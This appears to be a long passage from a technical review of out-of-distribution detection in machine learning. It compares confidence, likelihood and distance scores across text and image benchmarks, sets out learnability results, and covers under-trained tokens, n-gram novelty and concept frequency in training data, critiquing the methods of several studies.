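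The distance of a combination is the number of features that separate it from the nearest training combination. Training covers red squares moving up and the three combinations that differ from it in one feature. Three other combinations, such as a blue cross moving up, are at distance 1, and the blue cross moving left is at distance 2. The object's size and position vary at random throughout. A second task, "Rotate", has the same structure, but the instruction is to turn the object by 90 or 180 degrees.

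The table gives the share of "Translate" pictures in which every pixel was correct. The object-centred model is designed to separate a scene into objects. The researchers restricted the line-copying network to copying whole rows and columns of pixels because this suits the task.

| Network | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected and convolutional networks | At most 10% | 0% |
| Transformer | About 40% | 0% |
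| Object-centred model | 1.3% | 0% |
| Line-copying network | 100% | 100% |

For the transformer, the added distance clearly matters. But the four training combinations are an anchor and its neighbours, so if the effects of colour, shape and instruction were additive, these four would determine all the others, at both distance 1 and distance 2. On "Rotate", where the distances are the same, no network generalised meaningfully, and the line-copying network solved only part of the test at distance 1. Distance therefore can't predict performance without information about the network and the task. It also counts a change of colour and a change of instruction as equal steps, although they affect the pixels in very different ways.

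A picture is scored as wrong if even one pixel is wrong. At distance 1 on "Rotate", the object-centred model got no picture fully right, but in 53% of cases it applied the correct rotation to a wrong shape. At distance 1 on "Translate", the convolutional network usually copied the object correctly but moved it in the wrong direction, using the movement it had seen with that object in training. It had learned the object and its movement as a single unit, much as the animal classifiers had apparently learned a species together with its surroundings.

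Dimitriadis and Samothrakis conclude that high accuracy on unseen combinations does not prove that a network has learned reusable parts. They could see which input pixel each output pixel came from, which showed that the line-copying network was rearranging rows and columns without treating the object as a unit. Its failure on "Rotate" supports their conclusion. But on "Translate" alone, moving lines of pixels and moving an object produce the same correct picture, so training on that task could not have favored either method.

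## Whether detectors agree on which inputs are out of distribution

In the experiments above, researchers knew which combinations were missing from training because they had removed them. Operators of deployed systems rarely know this, so they rely on a detector, a program that scores how unfamiliar each input looks. If "out of distribution" (OOD) named a single property, good detectors should mostly agree about which inputs have it, as mercury and electronic thermometers agree about which of two baths is hotter.

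Detectors may disagree about which inputs are out of distribution even if the property exists, because some of them may be inaccurate. The pattern of errors is more informative. An inaccurate detector should do badly on most kinds of input. But if two detectors measure different things, each should do better than the other on some kinds, and we should be able to predict which does better on each. Agreement can also be weak evidence that detectors measure the same property, since almost any score can separate a photograph of a cat from random pixels.

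Most tests of detectors count an input as OOD if it comes from a different dataset than the training data, whether or not it is outside the support of the training distribution.

### Confidence, likelihood and distance

A confidence score is the highest probability that a classifier gives to any label. A picture that gets 40% for "cube", 35% for "sphere" and 25% for "cone" is more likely to be flagged as out of distribution than one that gets 97% for "cube".

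A likelihood score comes from a generative model, which assigns probabilities to the inputs themselves. For text, the score is usually the average log-probability per token, and low values suggest that the input is out of distribution. For continuous data, the score depends on the choice of coordinates, and for long texts, the most probable strings can be atypical.

A distance score measures how far an input's embedding is from the average embedding of the nearest class. The usual version is the Mahalanobis distance d, given by

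d² = (e − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (e − μ),

where e is the new embedding, μ is the class average, and Σ records how much the training embeddings vary in each direction. If they typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by 1 unit in another, a gap of 5 units counts as only 0.5 in the first direction but as 5 in the second.

These scores can disagree about the green cube even if all of them work perfectly. Suppose a classifier that names shapes has learned to ignore colour. It labels the green cube a cube with high confidence and gives it the same embedding as a red cube, so neither confidence nor distance flags it. A generative model that has learned the six familiar pairs gives the green cube a very low probability and flags it. The classifier's high confidence is justified even though the green cube is outside the support.

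Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random OOD input a higher OOD score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. An AUROC well below 50% means that the detector tends to give familiar inputs the higher scores.

### New styles and new classes of text

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, predicted which score would win on which kind of text. They divide a text into semantic features, which help to determine its label, and background features, which don't. In a film review, "beautifully" is semantic because it suggests a positive verdict, while "movie" is background. If s stands for the semantic features, b for the background and y for the label, then an ideal classifier's probabilities satisfy

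p(y | s, b) ∝ p(b | y) × p(s | y) × p(y) ∝ p(s | y) × p(y).

The background term is the same for every label, so it cancels out of the confidence score, which should therefore miss a change from film reviews to book reviews. A likelihood score could detect that change because it depends on every word.

The derivation doesn't apply when the background contains an unseen value. If the word "book" never occurs in training, its probability is zero for every label, and the formula divides zero by zero. Probability theory then doesn't determine what an ideal classifier should output, and a real network could output anything. The argument therefore covers only shifts in how often familiar background features occur.

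Arora and colleagues tested the prediction on 14 pairs of English datasets. They trained a classifier, RoBERTa, and a generative model, GPT-2, on the familiar dataset in each pair and then mixed in texts from the other. The table shows the AUROC for six of the pairs.

| Familiar texts | OOD texts | What changes | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, five commonest categories | News, 36 other categories | Classes | 60.2% | 78.9% |
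| Encyclopedia entries, four categories | Entries in ten other categories | Classes | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 98.7% | 57.5% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 77.9% | 67.1% |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Background | 81.2% | 45.1% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | Background | 68.0% | 76.5% |

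Likelihood did better than confidence on 11 of the 12 pairs with a change of background, all but the last row. Confidence did better on both pairs with new classes. Two pairs is a small sample, but a further experiment with the news data supports the result. As Arora and colleagues moved more categories out of training, confidence became better at detecting them.

The accuracy figures suggest that many of the apparent failures of confidence were correct results. The classifier trained on SST-2 got 93.8% of film reviews right and 94.4% of business reviews, so there was no reason to expect its confidence to be lower on restaurant reviews. The likelihood score was also correct, because restaurant reviews do use different words from film reviews. Likelihood is the better score here for detecting a change in the text, while confidence is better for judging whether the classifier still works.

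Other results do look like detector failures, because both standard scores, likelihood and confidence, missed differences that were real and easy to find. In one test, a program misspelled one word in the first sentence of each MNLI pair. A simple word-counting classifier, given examples of both kinds, distinguished the misspelled pairs from the originals with an AUROC of 98.4%, compared with 43.9% for likelihood and 57.7% for confidence. When the program added "and true is true" five times to the first sentence instead, likelihood's AUROC fell to 19.6%, because GPT-2 finds repetition easy to predict.

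### Photographs with several familiar objects

In text, a change of background usually alters thousands of word frequencies at once. The image benchmark BROAD, from *Expecting The Unexpected*, includes a test that is closer to a single discrete feature. Its familiar data is ImageNet, in which each photograph is labeled with one of 1,000 classes. The test consists of 2,000 photographs that each show objects from at least two of those classes. A system that looks for dangerous objects might label a picture of a knife and a hat as "hat", and the operator would want a warning.

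To build this set, the researchers found 17 kinds of object that occur in both ImageNet and COCO, a collection whose labels list every object in a scene. They kept the COCO pictures with at least two of these kinds and chose the ones in which the second-largest kind took up the most space. COCO pictures could also differ from ImageNet pictures in other ways, so they made a control set of COCO pictures with only one of the 17 kinds. Every detector performed at about chance level on the control set, which suggests that the detectors responded mainly to the number of objects rather than the source of the photographs. The pasted elephant example couldn't separate these two explanations.

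The table gives the AUROC for detectors that use a vision transformer.

| Score | New classes | Blur, noise and similar damage | Several familiar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 90.6% | 78.6% | 71.9% |
| Distance, last layer | 97.4% | 83.3% | 63.4% |
| Distance, average of all layers | 89.2% | 95.6% | 26.1% |

Confidence and the all-layer distance detect new classes about equally well but give opposite results on pictures with several objects, so a benchmark with only new classes would not reveal the difference. The distance score rates pictures with several objects as more ordinary than ImageNet pictures about three times out of four. Reversing the score would raise its AUROC on these pictures to 73.9%, slightly better than confidence, but reduce its AUROC on new classes to 10.8%, so no single threshold on it can detect both kinds of picture.

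*Expecting The Unexpected* combines several scores by fitting a joint probability distribution to them, then flags inputs with an unusual combination of values. With the vision transformer, this raises the average over the benchmark's five kinds of shift to 84.4%, from 77.6% for the best single score. The gain makes sense if the scores measure partly different things, because combining copies of one measurement would add little.

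Confidence probably falls on these pictures because the classifier has to divide its probability between two correct labels. A blurred photograph of a single dog can also lower confidence, so low confidence doesn't show that a combination is new. These combinations may not be new anyway. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that many ImageNet photographs already show objects from several classes, and they count such photographs as clearly in distribution. BROAD counts very similar photographs as OOD, so a detector that flags a picture of a dog beside a cat is correct by BROAD's labels but raises a false alarm by Li, Lu and colleagues' standard.

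### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues accept that inputs can come from a different distribution, but they think the detectors measure something else. Their main example is a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs. Training rewards learning features that separate the two, such as ear shape, but not features they have in common. If an airplane's wings resemble pointed ears, the classifier may label the airplane a cat with high confidence. The airplane's embedding may also be close to those of cats, because the network discarded the features that would have set it apart.

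They demonstrated this with a network that had learned to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so the embeddings of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the distance score had an AUROC of only 53.7%.

The problem also occurs in larger networks. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from OOD embeddings, using labelled examples of both, which a real detector would lack. Even so, for the largest network they tested, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5% short of a perfect score on a hard dataset. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong. A linear classifier can produce only flat boundaries, while the Mahalanobis distance can produce curved ones, so another method might find differences that the linear classifier misses.

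Their results on choosing directions in the embedding space are more relevant to whether OOD is one property. Detection improved by more than ten percentage points on average when they kept only the directions that best separated a particular OOD dataset. But the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others. The networks apparently had no direction that distinguished OOD inputs across all the datasets.

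Adding a class for "anything else" is only a partial remedy, because the classifier may learn to use it only for things that resemble that class's training examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

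Generative models have the same difficulty, because an input can be improbable without being evidence for a different source. Suppose familiar numbers follow a bell curve around 0, OOD numbers follow one around 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers assigns −3 and 3 the same low probability, though only 3 is evidence for the OOD source. Its AUROC is 85.5%. A bad model that places the familiar numbers far below zero assigns lower probabilities to larger numbers and scores 92.1%, the best possible result. It scores higher only because its error happens to be in the right direction, which nobody could know without information about the OOD data.

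The cat-and-dog argument shows that detection is not guaranteed to succeed, and it is most convincing for classifiers with few classes. A network that separates 1,000 classes needs many more features, and some of them will also distinguish unfamiliar objects. This fits the scores of around 90% for new classes on BROAD. Li and colleagues agree that training on many classes generally helps.

### When detection is possible in principle

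*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, by Garov and Chaudhuri, describes a learner that trains directly on familiar inputs rather than on a classifier's embeddings. It must find a rule that separates familiar inputs from OOD inputs without any OOD examples. The learner is also given a list of possible pairs of distributions, one familiar and one OOD, and must succeed for every pair.

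Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if a number of training examples fixed in advance is enough to reach a given error, whichever pair on the list is the true one. It is non-uniformly learnable if the learner always stops with a good enough rule, but the number of examples it needs depends on the true pair.

| Assumption about the two distributions | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
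|---|---|---|
| The supports don't overlap | Not in general | Not in general |
| The supports are more than a distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar support has a limited diameter |
| The supports don't overlap, and one distribution has a suitably smooth density | Yes | Yes, with the same limit |
| The supports don't overlap, and the familiar one is convex (has no dents or gaps) | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
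| The same, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | No, even with the limit |

The learner for the second row accepts every input within τ of a training example and rejects the rest. An input that close cannot be OOD, because the supports would then be too near each other. Any input farther away could be OOD under some pair on the list.

For words and shapes, only the second row helps, because discrete distributions have no density and a set of separate points is not convex. If distance is the number of features or words that differ, discrete supports that don't overlap always have a gap between them, since two different inputs differ in at least one place. So τ can be ½, and the learner then accepts exactly the inputs it has already seen.

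This works well for the coloured shapes. After 100 pictures from the first program, the chance that any of the six familiar pairs is still missing is less than one in ten million, so the learner accepts all six and rejects the green cube. The same guarantee is useless for sentences, because if there are 10<sup>20</sup> equally likely sensible strings of 20 tokens, the learner needs about 7 × 10<sup>19</sup> examples before it accepts half of them.

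A larger τ would let the learner accept new sentences that are close to old ones, but this works only if no OOD input is that close. The green cube is one change away from the red cube, so τ must be less than 1. To accept new sentences without accepting green cubes, we need a distance that treats some changes as small and others as large. Embeddings are an attempt to provide such a distance, but they bring back the problem that Li and colleagues describe.

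### Judging detectors by the errors they catch

Joris Guérin and colleagues propose judging monitors, the detectors that check a model while it is in use, by whether they catch the model's errors rather than whether they recognise inputs from another dataset. By this standard, most of the likelihood score's alarms about the business reviews were false, since the classifier labelled 94.4% of those reviews correctly.

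This is the right standard for many engineers, and it resolves some disagreements between detectors. A monitor no longer has to flag a new camera or an unfamiliar word that does no harm. The two standards overlap. *Expecting The Unexpected* scored detectors both on finding altered pictures and on finding the ones the classifier got wrong, and the detectors' relative performance was much the same for adversarial changes and for damage such as blur.

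But the standard requires a correct answer for every input. The benchmark treats the correct label as undefined for new classes and for pictures with several objects, so it excludes them from its error tests. To judge whether "dog" is an error for a picture of a dog and a cat, someone has to decide whether the classifier's job is to name one object or list them all.

Error rates also depend on the test distribution. The classifier that always answers "cube" is rarely wrong on the 90% red-cube set but usually wrong on the training distribution, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would look tolerable on the first and terrible on the second. Anyone who claims that a monitor will catch future errors has to specify which inputs it will receive and how they relate to the test inputs. The proposal makes "OOD" largely unnecessary as a label for single inputs, but it still needs the concept of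 distribution shift.

### Typos inside a network

Confidence and likelihood come from a model's output, but Suresh and colleagues looked at the intermediate layers of the small character-level model, which was trained only on stories with essentially no misspellings. They introduced typos by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, or changing capitals. Most of the resulting words were new to the model, though a swap can produce a real word, as when "from" becomes "form".

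Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal vectors. It turns each vector x into a longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from z:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz.

Here x̂ is the rebuilt vector, and the function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖<sub>1</sub>.

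The first term penalises poor copies, the second penalises large or numerous entries in z, and λ sets the balance between them. On familiar text, the autoencoder should therefore need only a few active entries to make a good copy. Suresh and colleagues reasoned that on unfamiliar text it would need more entries or make a worse copy.

The number of different active entries rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words. When every word contained a typo, the model's sixth layer used nearly 30% more entries than it did for clean text. So the network responded to unseen combinations of familiar letters, and no researcher had to specify which combinations counted as unseen.

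They also combined both signs of unfamiliarity in an "energy score":

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ<sub>i</sub> z<sub>i</sub> log((1 − p<sub>i</sub>)/p<sub>i</sub>),

where s is the typical copying error on training text and p<sub>i</sub> is how often entry i is active there. An entry that is active half the time adds nothing to the score, while one that is active 1% of the time adds 4.6 times its strength. The average score was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 for the same stories with typos in half the words. Modern poems scored 558.0 and Shakespeare 600.4, so Shakespeare seemed stranger to this model than stories with half their words misspelt. The energy score puts spelling, vocabulary and style on one scale, and a high value doesn't show which of them is unusual.

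Suresh and colleagues also checked directly whether detectors agree about the same texts, which few studies do. They correlated the energy score with the Mahalanobis distance and with entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

| Scores compared | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and entropy | 0.09 | 0.43 |
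| Energy and distance | −0.07 | 0.66 |
| Entropy and distance | 0.06 | 0.37 |

The scores hardly agree when texts contain few typos, even though some of them can distinguish clean from misspelt texts. At 20% typos, the AUROC for this task was 81.5% for energy, 76.2% for distance and only 57.3% for entropy.

Even the higher correlations at 80% typos may overstate the agreement. The calculation appears to pool clean and misspelt texts, so any two scores that separate those groups will correlate, even if their rankings within each group are unrelated. With groups of equal size and normally distributed scores, this effect alone would give energy and distance a correlation of about 0.75 at 80% typos and 0.24 at 20%. The observed correlations are lower, so they are not evidence that the two scores agree about which individual texts are unusual. The scores seem to respond to different effects of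 the same typos.

Suresh and colleagues found another difference between the scores when they trained the model further on misspelt texts. Training on texts with high energy scores improved the model's handling of typos more than training on texts with low scores. Choosing texts by distance helped less, and choosing them by entropy made almost no difference. The energy score is therefore the best of the three for choosing training texts, but not necessarily the correct measure of OOD for catching a classifier's mistakes.

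### A missing chemical element

Containing a given chemical element seems to be a clear case of a discrete feature, since a compound either contains fluorine or doesn't. The materials scientist Kangming Li and colleagues withheld every compound containing a given element from training, then tested models on those compounds. Although the models had never seen the element in training, in many of these tests the compounds lay in regions of the models' representation that the training data covered well.

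This can happen because materials scientists often describe elements by properties such as atomic weight and number of outer electrons. An element whose name is new can still have values close to those of familiar elements on every property. In 1871, Dmitri Mendeleev used the same kind of similarity to predict the properties of gallium, then undiscovered, from the elements around it in the periodic table.

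A detector that checks names would flag every compound in such a test, while one that measures distance in the representation would pass many of them. The two results are compatible because the detectors describe the inputs differently, just as a yellow cube has an unseen value when described by colour name but only a new combination of values when described by screen lights. Distance is the more useful measure here of how hard the test is. A model that succeeds on a withheld element in a well-covered region may only have interpolated between similar compounds, so its success is weak evidence that it can handle an element unlike those in its training data.

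## Checks of what pretrained models have seen

Developers of large models don't withhold a chosen word or kind of picture from the web data before training, the way the materials scientists withheld a chemical element. Whether such a model has seen a particular word or kind of picture therefore depends on what its training data happen to contain. The developers of a few models, such as OLMo and Pythia, have published their training data, which anyone can search. The data for GPT, Claude and Gemini are closed, so outsiders have to infer their contents from how the models behave.

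### Tokens that training hardly touched

The closest real case to a word outside the training data is a token in a language model's vocabulary that got almost no training. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) searched 24 open models for such tokens.

Some tokens are rare or absent in a model's training data because developers usually choose the tokens before they train the model, and often from different text. The standard method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. A string that is common in the text used to choose tokens gets its own token even if the training data lack it. The developers of the code model StarCoder2 published the text they used to choose its tokens. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to one document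 in it, which repeated a line of garbled Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be.

Merging also leaves fragments of longer tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has a token for "TheNitromeFan" and another for "TheNitrome". Text with the full name uses the longer token, so the shorter one almost never occurs, even though its letters appear in that text.

A network looks up an embedding for each input token. Apart from weight decay, training changes this embedding only when the token occurs in the input. Weight decay, used in many models, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it shrinks them by one part in 100,000 per step, an embedding that gets no other update has less than 1% of its original length after 500,000 steps.

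The network also needs a vector e<sub>i</sub> for each token it might write. The token's score in the softmax is the product of e<sub>i</sub> and the network's internal vector h at that position. If p<sub>i</sub> is the resulting probability, a simple training step of size η changes e<sub>i</sub> by

η(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)h if token i is the right answer, and by −ηp<sub>i</sub>h if it is not.

A token that is never the right answer only ever moves away from h. All such tokens therefore drift in much the same direction.

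Land and Bartolo use both effects. If a model has separate vectors for reading and writing, they rank the tokens by the length of their input embeddings, with the shortest first. If it has only one set, they average the vectors of some tokens known to be unused, call the result u, and rank the others by their cosine distance from it:

1 − (e<sub>i</sub> · u) / (‖e<sub>i</sub>‖ ‖u‖).

This is 0 when the two vectors point the same way. They then prompt the model to repeat each token in the top 2% of the ranking. A token counts as confirmed if the model always gives it a probability below 1%.

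This last step tests only behaviour. Land and Bartolo describe it as verifying that the tokens are out of distribution (OOD), but a model might fail to repeat a token for other reasons. OLMo allows an independent check because its developers supplied the number of times each token occurred in training. The rankings closely followed these counts across ten orders of magnitude, not just for the rarest tokens. When Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens instead of the top 2%, the number of confirmed tokens rose only from 175 to 191, so the ranking had missed few.

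| Model | Tokens on its list | Confirmed as under-trained | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.6% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |

GPT-J uses GPT-2's token list but was trained on different data, and it has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL. One of them is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which is not among those confirmed for GPT-2. GPT-NeoX has only ten, probably because its developers built its token list from the Pile, which was also its training data. OLMo reused that list with different training data and has more than 170. Whether a token is new to a model therefore depends on both the token list and the training corpus.

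The counts are rough. More than 80% of the candidates tested for Qwen1.5 32B were confirmed, so there are probably more beyond the 2% cut-off. Gemma 2B has four times as many confirmed candidates as Gemma 7B with the same list, perhaps because the larger model is better at repeating odd strings.

These tokens are unseen or nearly unseen values if we describe text by tokens, but mostly new arrangements of familiar parts if we describe it by letters. A small change in the text can switch a model's input from one to the other. For several models, "$PostalCodesNL" is a single under-trained token, but with different spacing before it the tokenizer splits the text differently. The difference matters because, in the COGS experiments with substituted words, T5 performed far better on invented strings of familiar fragments than on tokens with new embeddings. The Command R models also have over 1,400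 emoji tokens that no text can produce. These are untrained, but they can't appear in a test either.

Land and Bartolo tested closed models by asking them to repeat suspicious strings exactly. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many strings from their published token list. GPT-4o uses a new list with its own problem tokens, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. A few candidate strings confused Claude 2.1, but none confused Claude 3. These results end in 2024. Newer models may well have such tokens too, since they can arise whenever developers build the token list from one body of text and train the model on another. Developers can find them before the full training run by checking the list after a small test run.

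### How long a string has to be before it is new

When a model's training corpus is open, researchers can search it directly instead of inferring from embeddings what the model has seen. Merrill and colleagues searched the Pile and found that the share of n-grams that are novel rises steeply with their length, so a test's designer can make almost any share of its text count as unseen by choosing the length.

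Only 5% of pairs were new, but a passage of 100 tokens contains 99 pairs, so about five of them should be new. If new pairs were scattered at random, only about one passage in 160 would have none. Nearly everything people write would count as unseen if a single new pair were enough.

The choice of run length can even reverse a comparison. Merrill and colleagues also measured text that the Pythia models generated after training on the Pile. This text was less novel than text by people for runs of more than four tokens, but more novel for shorter runs. Someone could therefore accurately report that language models write either less or more original text than people, depending on the run length.

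Exact search also can't recognise near-copies. If someone copies a page from the Pile and replaces every tenth word with one that doesn't fit there, every run of ten words contains a replacement, so all of these runs may be new even though 90% of the page is copied. Only a fifth of the pairs of adjacent words contain a replacement, so the rest still match. A translation or careful paraphrase of a test question would leave hardly any long matches, yet a model that had read it would have an obvious advantage on that question. Finding no match is therefore good evidence that a string is unsampled, but much weaker evidence that its content is unsampled.

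Merrill and colleagues also found that models predict the end of a run better when the run appears more often in the training data. A search that returns only "present" or "absent" does not show how often the run appears.

### How often a concept occurs

In 2024, Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues examined how the frequency of concepts affects image models. Models such as CLIP are known for "zero-shot" recognition, the ability to name kinds of objects without being trained for the particular test. The researchers took about 4,000 concepts from standard tests and counted how often each one occurs in five public collections of captioned pictures. To avoid counting captions that mention an object the picture doesn't show, they compared the captions with the output of a program that tags the contents of images.

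Across 34 models, performance on a concept rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training examples containing it. If a model recognised a concept in 30% of pictures after ten training examples and gained ten percentage points with each tenfold increase, it would reach 40% after 100 examples and 70% after 100,000. Classifying concepts only as seen or unseen would group a concept with ten examples with one that has 100,000, despite the 40-point difference in recognition.

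The logarithm of zero is undefined, though, so a curve plotted against log frequency cannot include a concept that never occurred. It can show that frequency matters among the concepts a model has seen, but not whether the first few examples make a special difference. Counts of zero are also the least reliable, because a caption may use another name for the object and the tagging program may miss it. Rare concepts are also often harder to recognize for reasons other than their rarity. A specific type of aircraft appears in captions less often than "aircraft", but it would be harder to identify even if it were common, because it resembles other types.

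Removing data and training again gives more direct evidence. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues took LAION, a public collection of web images, removed the images most similar to those in several tests, and trained CLIP on the rest. Its accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies of the test images can't explain most of its success. In later work they trained only on natural photographs, and performance on drawings, paintings and similar images fell substantially. So whether a model has seen any examples of a visual style seems to matter a great deal.

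Frequency also matters for combinations. Helen Qu and Sang Michael Xie found in 2025 that CLIP recognises an object less reliably when it appears with another object whose name rarely occurs beside its own in captions. To keep this separate from the frequency of each word, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI),

PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance. In the world of coloured shapes, with logarithms to base 2, red and cube have a PMI of 0.58 under either program. Green and cube have a PMI of about −10 under the second program, which draws a green cube once in 10,000 pictures, and of minus infinity under the first, which never draws one. The measure thus puts unusual and impossible combinations on one scale, though a finite sample will often give minus infinity for both.

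Keysers and colleagues took nearly the opposite view when they gave frequency little weight in compound divergence. Each choice may suit its data. A network learning an artificial grammar may need only a few examples of a compound, but one learning from captioned photographs may need more examples of a concept, because captions are noisy and the concept looks different in every photograph.

### Objects that captions leave out

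Many kinds of object are so common that every large image model must have seen them, yet a chair at the edge of a street scene may still be unfamiliar in some sense. *OODBench* therefore considers whether training taught a model enough about an object in its situation, rather than whether the model has seen the object's category. It counts an object as OOD if the object has little to do with the main subject of the picture or has an unusual form.

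To find such objects automatically, they used CLIP and another model, BLIP-2, to score how well each picture matches the name of an object that annotators had marked in it. The paper shows that an ideal model trained to match pictures with captions, as CLIP is, would give the score

f(x, c) = τ × PMI(x, c) + b(x),

where x is the picture, c the name, τ a constant and b(x) a term that depends only on the picture. A low score should then mean that the picture gives little evidence for the name. The rule flags an object if its score is below 0.05 or if another name scores higher for the same picture. Objects flagged by both models form the harder half of the benchmark, and those flagged by only one form the easier half. People checked samples of the results.

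The second condition is too broad as the paper states it. Only one name can have the highest score, so in any picture with two marked kinds of object, at least one of them meets the condition, however ordinary the picture. The first condition also fits the theory poorly, because b(x) can differ between pictures while the threshold is fixed.

The final benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a picture contains a certain kind of object. Guessing gives 50%.

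| Model | Ordinary cases | Flagged by one model | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| InternVL2-8B | 90.9% | 69.6% | 59.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

These are large drops for everyday objects, even if newer models have since overtaken the ones in the table. Lack of exposure can't fully explain them, because telling Gemini to work step by step raised its accuracy on the hardest group from 63.5% to 73.5% without any further training. The same instruction improved InternVL2 by a similar amount but made GPT-4o worse.

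To show that the flagged cases are new, the researchers examined the training data of open models. Some of the test pictures come from the validation set of COCO, the collection with full lists of objects, but most models train on COCO's training set. A search for the test pictures themselves would therefore find almost nothing, for ordinary and flagged objects alike. So the researchers applied their rule to the COCO training pictures and checked whether each flagged object was mentioned in the captions, conversations or other annotations that a model had trained on with that picture. If it was, they counted the pair of picture and object as an overlap.

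They began with 93 models and kept the 50 whose developers had used COCO and disclosed the training data in enough detail. For 49 of these, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the overlap was at most 5%. If 49 of 50 randomly chosen models pass a test, we can be 95% confident that at least 89.4% of all such models would pass. With a stricter limit of 2%, only 27 models pass, and the lower bound drops to 39.3%.

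The bound assumes the 50 models are independent draws, but 13 of them are versions of InternVL2 and InternVL2.5, and versions of one model often share most of their data. The paper lists 14 families of included models. If each family counted once and one failed, the bound would be about 66%. The sample also leaves out most of the models in the benchmark's own results. Of the eight open models there, only the two InternVL models belong to families that passed the screening. The check also does not cover the benchmark's driving scenes, which come from other collections.

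A more basic problem is that the check counts overlap only when a caption mentions the object. All 50 models used COCO, so they may have trained on the same pictures used in the check, including the pixels of the flagged objects. Suppose a picture captioned "a woman cooking dinner" has a toaster in the background. A model trained on it has processed the toaster's pixels, and its training text probably mentions many other toasters in kitchens, but this caption does not connect the word with those pixels. The low overlap therefore shows that captions tend to omit such objects, not that the pictures lie outside the support of the training distribution, or even that this kind of scene is rare.

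Another test in the paper supports the same conclusion. The researchers compared the flagged training cases with the flagged validation cases, using image embeddings and object labels, and found no more difference than between random halves of the training cases. They did this to show that a conclusion about the training cases carries over to the validation cases. But if the two sets are alike, the benchmark's COCO pictures resemble pictures from the models' training data. These COCO pictures are better described as pictures of familiar scenes that weren't sampled for training, in which people seldom mention the relevant object.

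### Arguing from behaviour when the corpus is closed

No list of annotations is available for GPT-4o and Gemini, so *OODBench* bases its argument on accuracy. Both models did significantly worse on flagged objects than on ordinary ones. *OODBench* compares the size of the drop with the average drop of two open models, InternVL2-8B and InternVL2.5-8B, and concludes that the closed models respond to flagged objects as open models respond to OOD data.

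Two open models from one developer are a narrow basis for comparison, and the tolerance was generous. The researchers accepted any difference smaller than the spread between the open models, so the more those two differed, the easier it was for a closed model to match them. On the COCO pictures, one open model lost 27.7 points of accuracy and the other lost 17.3. GPT-4o's drop differed from their average by 4.7 to 6.1 points, which is clearly not zero but is within the tolerance of 7.0.

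The inference would be weak even with a hundred reference models. Unfamiliar pictures may lower accuracy, but so may small, blurred or half-hidden objects that are common in a model's training data. To address this, the researchers built a second test from cases that were difficult for an object detector. Accuracy fell by between 6 points (Gemini) and 33 points (LLaVA-NeXT) on these "hard" cases, and by 12 to 28 points on the flagged cases. Models that did worse on one test tended to do better on the other, with a correlation of −0.65 across nine models, though a correlation this strong could arise by chance about 6% of the time. Only 206 of the 5,079 flagged cases, about 4%, were also in the hard set.

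This is decent evidence that the two tests measure different things, but not that one of them measures unfamiliarity, because the researchers chose one set for being hard for a detector and the other for being hard for CLIP and BLIP-2. The choice of two scoring models has a similar weakness. The researchers tried between one and four, found that the tested models generally did worst on cases selected by two, and took this as a sign that two came closest to the models' real OOD data. If low accuracy is used to identify OOD data, the finding that models have low accuracy on it is guaranteed.

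A model's behaviour is stronger evidence of what it has seen in training when few other explanations fit. A model that can repeat almost any string but not "useRalative", a single token in its published token list, has probably had little training on that token. Few other causes would produce such a specific failure, and open models that share the list fail on the same string. Overlooking a chair in the background of an image is weaker evidence because it could have many causes.

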